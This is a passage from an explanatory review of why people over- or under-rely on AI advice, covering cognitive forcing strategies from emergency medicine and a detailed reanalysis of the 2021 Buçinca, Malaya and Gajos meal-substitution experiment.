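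The radiologists may have treated overlapping evidence as independent to save effort, because allowing for the overlap is hard. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* interprets the experiment in roughly this way. But people who had never learned to combine probabilities would make the same mistakes however hard they tried. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, which also suggests that the radiologists weren't holding back effort.

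Distrust doesn't explain the results well either, since only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues also considered legal liability. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave a disease a very low probability. If they were afraid of missing a disease, they might have raised their estimates when the AI's were higher but refused to lower them when the AI's were lower. The finding counts against this fear, though not against every concern about responsibility. Radiologists may have given more weight to their own reasons, which would fit the low weight they gave the AI but wouldn't explain the double counting.

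### Which response takes the least effort

Cognitive misers could accept wrong advice or reject correct advice, because either response can be the easy one. If the theory can explain either mistake after it happens, it explains very little unless it also predicts which mistake people will make in a given situation.

One way to do this is to identify the response that takes the least effort in the interface people are using. The miser account would then predict the following:

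| What the person sees | Response that takes the least effort | Expected mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer, already filled in | Leave it | Over-reliance |
| Their own first answer, already filled in, with contrary advice beside it | Keep it | Under-reliance |
| A button for requesting advice | Answer alone if the task is easy, ask and accept if it is hard | Missed advice on easy tasks, over-reliance on hard ones |

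Some existing results fit the idea that people choose whichever response is easier. Wolczynski and colleagues filled in people's first choices for them, and self-rated experts mostly kept those choices. Shaw and Nave's participants didn't have to answer before consulting the chatbot, and they usually followed its wrong advice. But these experiments used different tasks, AIs and people. Answering first also commits people to a view, besides making one response easier. *What's the Difference?* (2026) lists firm commitment to an initial belief among the conditions that strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already thinks.

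A fair test would have everyone answer first and then see the same mixture of right and wrong advice. The final screen would show some people their own answer already filled in, others the AI's answer, and the rest a blank. Experimenters would tell participants that a computer had chosen at random what to fill in, so that nobody took it as a hint. They would also vary how much work it took to change an answer, from a single click to going through the case again.

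If people reject correct AI advice to save effort, pre-filling the AI's answer should reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance. Both effects should be larger when changing the pre-filled answer takes more work, and among people who give up more money to avoid effort on an unrelated task such as the N-back. Overconfidence and algorithm aversion give no reason to expect this pattern.

Varying time pressure would provide a further test. Earlier experiments mostly suggest that people in a hurry rely more on machines. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites one such result, and *What's the Difference?* describes an experiment in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10. If hurried people choose whatever takes the least effort, they should reject more correct advice when their own answer is already filled in. If they instead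 accept more advice whichever answer is filled in, the ease of a response does not determine which mistake they make.

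## Cognitive forcing in medicine: the idea and its trials

Researchers studying AI advice borrowed from emergency medicine the idea of a step that makes people think before they decide. Emergency doctors treat strangers, often in a hurry and with incomplete information. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician in Nova Scotia, estimates in *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making* (2002) that they can make thousands of decisions in a shift. He argues that nobody could work at that pace without mental shortcuts, but that the shortcuts sometimes produce a wrong diagnosis.

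### From safety design to diagnosis

In safety design, a forcing function is a feature that prevents people from making a particular error. For example, a microwave oven won't run with its door open. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) gives the hospital example of removing concentrated potassium solutions from the wards. Injecting one by mistake can stop a patient's heart. If there are none on the ward, a nurse can't pick one up by mistake, and preventing the error doesn't require anyone to think harder.

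In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Croskerry proposed that doctors learn to watch their own thinking, a skill psychologists call metacognition. They would learn where quick judgment tends to go wrong and prepare rules for those situations. He called these rules cognitive forcing strategies and described three levels of them.

A universal strategy applies to any patient. For example, a doctor near the end of a night shift might notice they are tired, remember that tired people tend to settle for their first idea, and recheck the evidence before sending someone home.

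A generic strategy covers a broad type of problem. Croskerry's example is "rule out worst-case scenario". When a patient has chest pain, the doctor considers about five dangerous causes, including a heart attack and a tear in the aorta, before accepting a harmless explanation. Doctors who apply this rule too freely will order tests that their patients don't need.

A specific strategy deals with one known error. In *Achilles heels of the ED*, Croskerry describes a man who fell 15 feet from a ladder onto concrete in 1979. The emergency doctor X-rayed his ankles, found one broken, and looked no further. The man had also broken his heel, which another doctor discovered only after the ankle had healed. He eventually needed surgery that left one leg shorter. Croskerry calls the mistake "search satisficing", which means stopping once one good answer turns up. The matching strategy is to look for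 a second fracture whenever you find a first.

The boundaries between the levels are loose. In The Rheumatologist's *Debiasing Strategies*, one generic strategy is to ask what the second most likely diagnosis is, though a doctor could ask that about any patient. A specific strategy is to run a fixed set of tests for chest pain.

It is also unclear how much slow reasoning these strategies involve. Croskerry describes the worst-case rule as partly matching the patient against a memorized list. A doctor who has done this for years may do it automatically, so the rule could prevent errors without much analytic thinking.

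### Teaching a habit or building in a step

Croskerry and colleagues rank forcing functions by strength. Hard constraints, like the missing potassium, are the strongest. Explicit "if this, then this" rules, such as the rule about second fractures, are in the middle. Nudges, which only encourage a response, are the weakest. An order form that lists the most important tests first would be a nudge, because the doctor can still ignore the sequence.

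They use "forcing function" for all of these, including doctors' mental habits. A clearer usage reserves "cognitive forcing strategy" for a habit that people learn and must remember to apply, and "cognitive forcing function" for a step built into the decision itself. The rule about second fractures is a strategy if a doctor learns it in a seminar, but a function if the software won't accept an X-ray report until the doctor has answered a question about further fractures.

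Strategies and built-in steps can therefore fail in different ways. To use a strategy, people must notice that they need it, and Croskerry and colleagues concede that this is hard because biases mostly operate unconsciously. A doctor who feels certain has no obvious reason to start a self-check. A built-in step appears however certain the doctor feels, but it can't guarantee thought either. Software can require a second diagnosis, but the doctor can type the first thing that comes to mind. In that sense, "forcing" is too strong a word, since no such step constrains thinking as firmly as an empty shelf constrains a nurse.

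Croskerry and colleagues' list of forcing functions is broad. It includes statistical rules that predict a diagnosis at least as reliably as an expert's intuition. Such a rule can replace a doctor's reasoning instead of prompting it, and if it counts as a forcing function, AI advice would too. Croskerry and colleagues had no published examples for four of the nine entries, including the worst-case rule.

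### Borderline cases

On the narrower definition, a cognitive forcing function must be part of the procedure and must be meant to interrupt quick judgment and prompt analytic thinking. Some familiar safety measures meet only part of this definition.

| Measure | Does it interrupt the decision? | Is it meant to make people think? |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Only if work can't continue without it | Depends on the items |
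| Time-out | Yes, if the procedure requires it | Usually |
| Warning label | No, people can read past it | Yes |
| Forced delay | Yes | Yes, but it doesn't tell them what to think about |

Checklists have the best record in medicine. Croskerry and colleagues cite one that produced a lasting drop in bloodstream infections from catheters, and another that reduced deaths and complications after surgery. But many items on such lists are actions. Washing your hands prevents infection even if you're distracted, so these successes aren't good evidence that forced thinking improves judgment. A checklist that includes the question "What else could this be?" is much closer to a cognitive forcing function.

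"Time-out" can mean a planned pause in the operating room or a doctor's decision to stop and reconsider a diagnosis. Croskerry and colleagues class the operating-room pause as a way of slowing down, not as a forcing function, but it fits the narrower definition of a forcing function if the whole team has to stop. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in the second sense. That kind of time-out is a strategy, because the doctor has to remember to do it.

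A warning label doesn't count as cognitive forcing, since people can carry on without responding to it. It would count if they had to answer a question about the warning first. Croskerry and colleagues use a broader definition that includes the traditional warnings of clinical teaching, which would cover the saying that the most commonly missed fracture is the second.

A forced delay counts as a forcing function only because the definition concerns what a step is meant to do. People may spend the delay rechecking the evidence or just waiting. A forcing function can therefore fail because people don't think harder, or because they do and their decisions don't improve. An experimenter who records only the final answers can't tell which happened.

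### A seminar for medical students

The first controlled trial of training in cognitive forcing strategies appeared in 2014. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, studied 191 final-year students at McMaster University in Canada during a four-week placement in emergency medicine. In the first week, 145 students attended a 90-minute seminar, where they practiced on cases and learned to counter search satisficing and availability bias, the tendency to choose a common diagnosis because it comes to mind easily. The other 46 had that time for private study.

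More than three weeks later, the students took a computer-based exam that included six test cases, each with an X-ray or a heart tracing (ECG). Two cases had a second diagnosis to find, such as a dislocated finger in a patient with a broken hand. Two had only one diagnosis and were included to identify students who searched too much. In the other two, the correct diagnosis was uncommon and resembled a more familiar one.

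| | Trained | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Of those who looked, found the right one | 54% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. (The abstract presents the 54% and 48% as shares of all the students in each group, and the published counts don't fully settle which is right.)

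Judging by the third row, stopping too soon wasn't the students' only difficulty. Both groups named a second diagnosis where there was none more often than they looked for one where there was. Many students apparently couldn't tell which images showed a second abnormality, and advice to keep looking doesn't teach them how.

Sherbino and colleagues had enough students for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, so they would probably have missed a real improvement of 10 points. They also gave the seminar to the first eight groups to arrive and not to the next three, instead of randomizing the students. The long gap before the exam may also have mattered, although a smaller study by the same team, *The Effectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Decrease Diagnostic Error*, had found no benefit even immediately after training. That study had 56 students and no adequate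 control group.

### The SLOW checklist

O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, came closer to testing a built-in step. They devised the mnemonic SLOW to remind doctors to check whether they are sure (S), look for what is lacking and how the findings link together (L), consider the opposite (O) and consider the worst-case scenario (W). Medical professionals and students worked through ten online cases, each designed to provoke a particular bias. Half of them learned the mnemonic and had to complete an on-screen SLOW checklist after each case before moving on.

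People with the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for those without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from almost one case fewer to about half a case more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. O'Sullivan and Schofield had calculated that they needed about 168 people but ended up with 76, because about three quarters of the 300 who took part gave incomplete or unusable answers. Many of those quit after a question or two.

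The checklist didn't clearly slow people down, either. Those who used it took about 24.5 minutes in total and the others about 22.7, a difference that could be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some participants just clicked through it. A timer that counted upward on the screen to make people feel rushed may have encouraged this.

In separate interviews, 20 students and doctors thought aloud as they worked through the cases. Most tried the checklist and liked it, and O'Sullivan and Schofield thought it led to safer treatment plans. But having to explain themselves to an interviewer already gave participants a reason to think carefully, which someone clicking through a website at home may not have. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the checklist would work in practice.

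Participants may have been unable to solve some of the cases however long they thought. On the case about base rates, which depends on how common a condition is, 73 of 74 people answered incorrectly. O'Sullivan and Schofield maintain that their cases didn't require advanced knowledge, but Stanovich's virus problem suggests that this one did. Most people get the virus problem wrong because they don't know to count the false alarms.

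### Trials with better results, and the reviews

Other experiments have been more encouraging. In a randomized trial described by Hartigan and colleagues, mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors and ways to counter them made fewer mistakes on written cases about bipolar disorder in children. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* reports that final-year medical students did better on five cases after similar teaching, though that study was not randomized. Researchers have also developed other checklists. With one, described in *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors*, clinicians first ask what could threaten the patient's life or limb, and then "What if I am wrong?"

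In *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of ways to improve how doctors and trainees reason. They concluded that cognitive forcing strategies improved accuracy and people's judgments of how confident to be. Guided reflection had the most consistent results, succeeding across five studies. It is more demanding than a general reminder to be careful, because the doctor has to return to a case after making a first diagnosis, work through the findings for and against that diagnosis, and consider alternatives. Lambe and colleagues caution that the studies measured different things and mostly involved doctors early in their careers.

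Later reviewers disagree about the same literature. Hartigan and colleagues call the results for forcing strategies mixed. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, also calls the research mixed but thinks it leans toward a benefit "over a variety of outcome measures". However, some studies tested only whether trainees could recognize biases, not whether they made fewer errors. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, say that forcing strategies have proved ineffective at every level of training and in every specialty. This goes too far, given the trial on bipolar disorder. They also describe the McMaster trial as randomized, which it wasn't.

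Some of the disagreement may come from averaging over different biases. According to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, asking for several possible diagnoses at the start may be enough to reduce anchoring, but reducing confirmation bias often requires deliberately looking for evidence against the favored diagnosis.

### Biased intuition or missing knowledge

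A dispute about why doctors make mistakes underlies the mixed results. Croskerry mainly blames System 1, whose shortcuts produce a wrong answer that the doctor fails to question. Ginsburg likewise attributes medical errors largely to faulty thinking rather than ignorance. Geoffrey Norman, a medical education researcher at McMaster who worked on both the seminar trial and the 2024 paper, disagrees. He and his colleagues argue that fast and slow thinking both draw on what a doctor knows, especially from having seen many patients, and that gaps in this knowledge cause most errors.

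The case of the man who fell from the ladder shows how hard it is to separate haste from lack of knowledge. A doctor who stopped at the broken ankle may have been hasty, or may not have known how often such falls also break the heel. Croskerry attributes the missed heel fracture to both a lack of knowledge and search satisficing. His remedy, a rule to look for a second fracture, makes the doctor continue searching but also provides knowledge of what to look for, so its success wouldn't show that thinking harder was what helped.

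Pelaccia and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence for the knowledge view. In one experiment, doctors saw ECGs and chest X-rays for 0.175 to 1 second and judged whether they were normal. They were right roughly 70% to 83% of the time, and longer viewing helped only slightly. In another experiment, overall accuracy barely changed between 5 and 20 seconds, because people with more time found more real problems but also raised more false alarms. These results show that quick judgment can be accurate, but they are weaker evidence about diagnoses that require a doctor to combine a history, an examination and several tests.

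A second argument concerns how researchers identify bias. Pelaccia and colleagues describe a study in which members of a society devoted to improving diagnosis looked for biases in written cases. They agreed no more often than chance, and they reported twice as many biases when the case ended with a wrong diagnosis. These results cast doubt on studies that work backward from known errors, such as one in Hartigan and colleagues' review that found cognitive factors in 96% of malpractice claims over missed or delayed emergency diagnoses. Croskerry acknowledges that his own discussions of court cases are open to hindsight bias and require him to guess what the doctors were thinking. However, people can be biased even when experts disagree about which bias is involved.

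The best evidence that doctors often fail to use knowledge they already have comes from guided reflection. Sílvia Mamede, one of Croskerry's coauthors on the 2013 paper, and her colleagues found that guided reflection counteracted availability bias in hospital residents, who are qualified doctors still in training. Doctors who correct a diagnosis just by reconsidering it must have known enough to get it right. But reflection doesn't always work. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* cites an experiment on dengue fever in which it failed to correct some misdiagnoses.

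Another of Mamede's experiments, which Hartigan and colleagues summarize, suggests how to reconcile the two views. Deliberate thought made residents more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. The residents presumably had relevant knowledge that they hadn't used at first, while the students knew less and may have talked themselves out of correct answers. If so, a forcing function should help people who know enough to recognize an error and could harm those who don't.

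### What the trials can decide

For a forcing strategy to correct an error, a person has to remember it, seriously reconsider the case, and know enough to find the right answer. The possible gain shrinks at each stage. In an invented example, students would misdiagnose 50 out of 100 cases without training. After a seminar, they remember the strategy in 30% of those 50, seriously reconsider half of the cases in which they remember it, and can find the right answer in 40% of the cases they reconsider. The number of errors they correct is

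50 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 3.

If software asked the same question every time, nobody would have to remember it, and the number would rise to 50 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10. Neither figure subtracts any right answers that students change to wrong ones when they reconsider. Sherbino and colleagues' trial was probably too small to detect either effect, so its result is evidence against a large benefit from one seminar but only weak evidence about a small benefit or a step built into software.

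The two negative trials also don't settle the dispute over knowledge. Trained students at McMaster were hardly more likely than others to look for a second diagnosis, and the SLOW checklist didn't detectably increase the time people spent. The interventions didn't get people to think much more, so both seem to have failed before knowledge could make a difference. Supporters of cognitive forcing can reasonably blame the method of delivery.

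Hartigan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Norman and coworkers encouraged residents to slow down. The residents spent more time on the cases but were no more accurate. Unlike guided reflection, an instruction to slow down doesn't direct attention to anything in particular, but the result makes it doubtful that a delay alone would improve diagnosis.

It is also unclear how far these findings apply to experienced doctors treating real patients. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, a 2025 review, notes that researchers have studied doctors' thinking mainly in experiments and simulations. Many participants have been students. Sherbino and colleagues point out that beginners tend to reason slowly and deliberately anyway, because they haven't seen enough patients to recognize a disease at a glance. Experienced doctors rely more on quick judgment, so a strategy for interrupting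 it might help them more.

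## The 2021 experiment that brought cognitive forcing to AI advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing from medicine to AI advice. They built the forcing steps into the software, so participants, unlike the McMaster students, didn't have to remember a strategy. They predicted these steps would help people catch the AI's mistakes and so raise the combined accuracy of person and AI. People did catch more mistakes, but combined accuracy barely changed.

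### The meal task

Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping the flavor similar. They first chose an ingredient to remove, from a list of about ten that included some ingredients not on the plate. They then chose a replacement from another list of about ten. Every meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the others, so the first choice had a clear right answer. Someone guessing would find that ingredient about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

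The right replacement was much harder to work out. Buçinca and colleagues used data on the flavor molecules in 936 ingredients and calculated

flavor similarity = number of molecules in both ingredients ÷ number in either.

They then ranked replacements by the harmonic mean of this similarity and the share of carbohydrates saved, which favors replacements that do fairly well on both. In an invented example, a replacement with 60% similarity that saves 60% of the carbohydrates scores 0.60, while one with 30% similarity that saves 90% scores 0.45. Only the top-ranked replacement counted as correct, and nobody could calculate the ranking from a photograph.

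The simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested four replacements for the one highest in carbohydrates, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity of each. When it was wrong, it had missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the next highest, which had few. On a plate of rice and broccoli, for example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. Participants could notice the error by comparing the list with the photograph.

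Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and kept 199 of them. They dropped 49 people who, on more than 55% of the questions, had chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate, and 12 who had used only exploratory designs that the paper leaves out. Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block. The first question in each block was for practice. The AI was right on 9 of the other 12, or 75%.

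### The forcing designs

In one of the six designs, participants worked without AI. Two others represented ordinary practice and showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. The other three were the forcing designs.

| Forcing design | What participants experienced | Why it might make them think |
|---|---|---|
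| Advice on request | They saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button | People may pay more attention to advice they have asked for |
| Own answer first | They answered alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer | People may be curious about why the AI disagrees |
| Wait | They saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds, then the suggestion and explanation | People may form their own answer in the meantime and check the explanation against it |

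Some later descriptions of these designs are wrong. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that participants had to consider why the AI's suggestion might be wrong. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* mentions a checklist and a timer that stopped people from answering too quickly. Buçinca and colleagues tested none of these. Their forcing designs changed when or whether people saw the advice, but didn't tell them what to look for. In that respect, the designs resemble Norman's instruction to slow down more than Mamede's guided reflection.

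The forcing designs also included the explanation used in the ordinary designs. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding forcing to explanations, but not whether forcing would work without them.

### When the AI was wrong

The table gives the share of questions that people answered correctly. "Both choices" means they found the high-carbohydrate ingredient and chose the best replacement. The two rows for right advice are derived from the published averages, as explained below. The figures for people without AI, who saw no advice, are for the same questions.

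| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding the ingredient** | | | |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (derived) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Both choices** | | | |
| AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI right (derived) | 17% | 46% | 41% |
| All questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, people given ordinary explanations found the right ingredient slightly less often than they would have by guessing at random. Cognitive forcing more than tripled the success rate, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI.

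Over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient fell from 64% with ordinary explanations to 48% with cognitive forcing. The share of participants who chose some other wrong ingredient hardly changed (27% and 26%). So the people who stopped following the AI mostly found the correct ingredient, which suggests they were already able to find it.

The results of people who worked alone support this. They did slightly better on the questions the AI got wrong than on the rest, whereas in Chen and colleagues' tutoring experiment, the AI's errors fell on items that people also found hard. So inability to find the answer explains less of the over-reliance here than in the tutoring experiment. The results are consistent with people saving effort, but also with their trusting an AI that was right three times out of four.

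Counting both choices together, forcing raised accuracy after wrong advice from 3% to 9%, a statistically significant gain. Over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. In every group, only about a third of the people who found the right ingredient to replace after wrong advice also chose the best replacement. The AI's suggested replacements didn't help them because they were for a different ingredient. Forcing helped people notice the AI's error but apparently didn't help them with the calculation needed to choose a replacement.

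Jessica Hullman (2022), in *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, suggests using the effect of forcing to show how much of a problem comes from inattention, and as a baseline for judging more elaborate remedies. In the 2021 experiment, wrong advice with an ordinary explanation lowered accuracy by 41 points compared with no AI, and forcing recovered 19 of them. By this measure, inattention would explain a little under half of the lost accuracy. This estimate assumes that the forcing steps fully restored people's attention and had no other effect, and either assumption could be wrong.

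### The cost when the AI was right

Buçinca and colleagues don't report accuracy on the questions where the AI was right, but the combined-accuracy formula gives it. Because a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong,

accuracy when the AI is right = (accuracy on all questions − 0.25 × accuracy when the AI is wrong) ÷ 0.75.

For finding the ingredient, this gives

- ordinary explanations: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%
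- forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%.

Out of every 100 questions, people with forcing therefore got about 0.25 × 19 = 4.8 more correct when the advice was wrong and about 0.75 × 5 = 3.8 fewer correct when it was right, a net gain of about one. For both choices together, the same calculation gives a gain of 1.5 and a loss of 3.5, so people made about two more mistakes per 100 questions with forcing.

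These derived figures are approximate because the published averages are rounded and statistically adjusted. The loss when the advice was right could also be due to chance, but its direction fits a remark in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) that methods such as cognitive forcing reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

The experiment also doesn't rule out an effect of forcing on combined accuracy. Each group's average for finding the ingredient has a standard error of about 2 points. By a rough calculation, forcing could lower accuracy by up to 5 points or raise it by up to 7. A benefit as large as the 19-point gain on wrong advice is very unlikely, but a smaller, useful one is possible.

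When finding the ingredient, people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone because they gave wrong answers when it was right. Buçinca and colleagues put part of the blame on over-reliance, but that can't explain the gap on this task, because someone who accepted every suggestion would have matched the AI's 75%. With ordinary explanations, people lost about 21 correct answers per 100 questions this way and gained back only 2 by correcting the AI's mistakes (75 − 21 + 2 = 56). With forcing, they lost about 25 and gained back about 7. Helping people recognize good advice could have improved their accuracy by more than forcing did.

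### Did people just ignore the AI more often?

A forcing step could reduce over-reliance simply by making people ignore the AI. We can check this using the published averages. Suppose people with ordinary explanations had ignored a random share of the suggestions and answered those questions as well as people without AI did. To raise their accuracy from 8% to 27% when the advice was wrong, they would have had to ignore about 46% of all suggestions. Their accuracy would then have dropped from 72% to about 57% when the advice was right, and from 56% to about 50% across all questions.

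People with forcing did much better than that, scoring 67% when the advice was right and 57% overall. They were evidently more likely to go against the AI when it was wrong. This calculation is also derived and uses averages across three designs, but it is the experiment's best evidence that forcing made people more discerning.

Participants may not have examined the AI's explanations more closely. They could skip the advice for meals they felt sure about when it was available only on request, and they could keep answers they were confident in when they answered first. Either habit would have preserved many correct answers even if participants didn't analyze the AI's reasoning.

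### Trust, preference and complexity

Participants rated each design on five-point scales after using it.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| System was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Task was difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

People found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but both differences could be due to chance. Communications of the ACM reports that participants disliked the forcing designs, which overstates the result, since participants clearly preferred them to working without AI.

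Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless conclude that designers face a trade-off, because the steps that best reduce over-reliance are the ones people like least. Their main evidence is correlational. When a system's AI was wrong, people who trusted or liked the system more did worse, and people who found the task harder did better at finding the ingredient.

These correlations don't show that the forcing steps caused the dislike. Someone who trusts an AI will tend to follow more of its mistakes, so trust and poor performance on wrong advice would be correlated even if everyone had used the same system. The difference between the designs' average ratings is better evidence of the drawbacks of forcing, and only the difference in rated complexity was statistically significant.

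### People who enjoy thinking

If people over-rely on AI because they avoid effort, those who enjoy effortful thinking should need less cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait, called need for cognition, with four questions and split participants at the median score. The table shows how each half responded when the AI was wrong.

| | High need for cognition, ordinary | High need for cognition, forcing | Low need for cognition, ordinary | Low need for cognition, forcing |
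|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Got both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Adopted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |

With forcing, people with a high need for cognition and people with a low need for cognition both became significantly better at finding the ingredient. Only the high group improved significantly on both choices together, and only they adopted significantly fewer wrong suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think, and warn that it could widen the gap between the two groups.

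The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The study tested each group separately, and a significant gain in one group alongside a non-significant gain in the other doesn't establish that the gains differ. The two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, 21 and 17 points. For both choices together, the gains were 9 and 3 points, and a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that this difference could easily be due to chance. Across questions with right and wrong advice combined, neither group's accuracy changed significantly.

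The figures for ordinary explanations are harder to reconcile with the miser account. People who enjoyed thinking adopted 77% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 50% for everyone else. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments, by contrast, people with a higher need for cognition were less likely to accept wrong advice.

One possible reason is that the high group took the AI more seriously. By the derivation used above, they found the right ingredient on about 85% of the questions with correct advice, compared with about 57% for the low group. When the advice was wrong, many people in the low group chose a different wrong ingredient, so their lower over-reliance rate didn't reflect better judgment. Some may have paid little attention to the meal or the AI, which a cognitive miser might do as readily as copy the AI.

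People with a high need for cognition trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones (3.56 against 3.89) and liked them less (3.44 against 3.75), while the others rated the two kinds of design about equally. Buçinca and colleagues speculate that people who don't enjoy thinking might benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it, but their experiment didn't test stricter forcing.

### Limits of the design

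The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the results above are for all of them together, but their effects may still have differed. Judging by the number of answers Buçinca and colleagues analyzed, about 44 people used each design, and each person saw only three wrong suggestions. By a rough calculation, the experiment would probably have missed a difference of less than about 20 points between two forcing designs. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) attributes the reduction in over-reliance to answering first, but the published comparison doesn't isolate that design's effect.

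The participants were online workers who earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, plus a $3 bonus for the best performer in each of three batches. The stakes were low, since no one would eat the meals. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when more money was at stake, so the low stakes here may have increased over-reliance, leaving more for cognitive forcing to correct. Professionals might also respond differently. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

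The rule for dropping participants may also have affected the comparison. Careless participants who copied the AI always named an ingredient that was on the plate, so they stayed in the data, but those who clicked at random without the AI's help might have been dropped. This could make people without AI, and perhaps people with forcing, look more capable than they were. Each participant used two designs, which probably limits the problem.

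In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) complains that researchers in the field rely on small samples, seldom preregister their analyses and rarely share their data. Collins advises readers to change their minds only slightly until independent, preregistered experiments agree. That advice applies to the 2021 experiment, particularly to the results split by need for cognition, although Collins wasn't criticizing this experiment specifically.

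Whenever the AI was wrong, it had overlooked an ingredient that was visible in the photograph. People could catch this with a second look and some basic knowledge of food. A wrong medical prognosis or legal argument may contain nothing so easy to spot, so extra thought might help much less. The balance of gains and losses also depends on the AI's 75% accuracy rate.

Buçinca and colleagues inferred analytic thinking from better answers, without measuring it directly. Their closest measure was a rating of how difficult people found the task, and cognitive forcing made no difference to it. If forcing had made people work much harder, they would probably have found the task harder.

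When people had to request advice, some of the benefit may have come from never seeing the AI's wrong suggestions. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues later recorded how often people clicked for advice when choosing exercises for fictional clients (*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). People with a low need for cognition clicked 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. A cognitive miser who doesn't click can't be misled by the advice, but also gets no help when the AI is right.

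The same 2024 work gives reason to doubt that over-reliance is a sign of shallow thinking. When the AI gave an explanation but no recommendation, people with a low need for cognition learned more about exercise than those who saw both, but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often. They had apparently engaged with the explanations and found the misleading ones convincing.

Answering first may also reduce over-reliance without making people think much about the AI's advice. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, had 268 people answer nutrition questions and tested whether they learned from the AI's explanations. When people answered first and then saw correct advice, their decisions improved, but they learned no more than people who were told only whether their answers were right. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may work by making people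 reflect on their own knowledge and trust their own judgment more.

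## Making people answer first or wait

Two of the forcing designs in the 2021 experiment, answering first and waiting, change only the timing of the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues had too few participants to detect a difference between the two designs' effects, but other researchers have studied each separately.

People who answer first examine the case before the AI's answer can influence them, and they can then compare its advice with their own answer. A delay gives people time to form a hypothesis but doesn't require them to give one.

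Either design could also fail. People who record an answer first may anchor on it and reject more correct advice. People who have to wait may not use the delay to think.

Over-reliance also falls when people give less weight to all advice, whether right or wrong. A better sign that a design works than a drop in over-reliance is a wider gap between the share of right advice people accept and the share of wrong advice they accept.

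| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People see the advice at once | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 77.5% |
| They answer first and give all advice less weight | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 72.5% |
| They answer first and judge advice better | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 82.5% |

### Predicting risk before seeing a score

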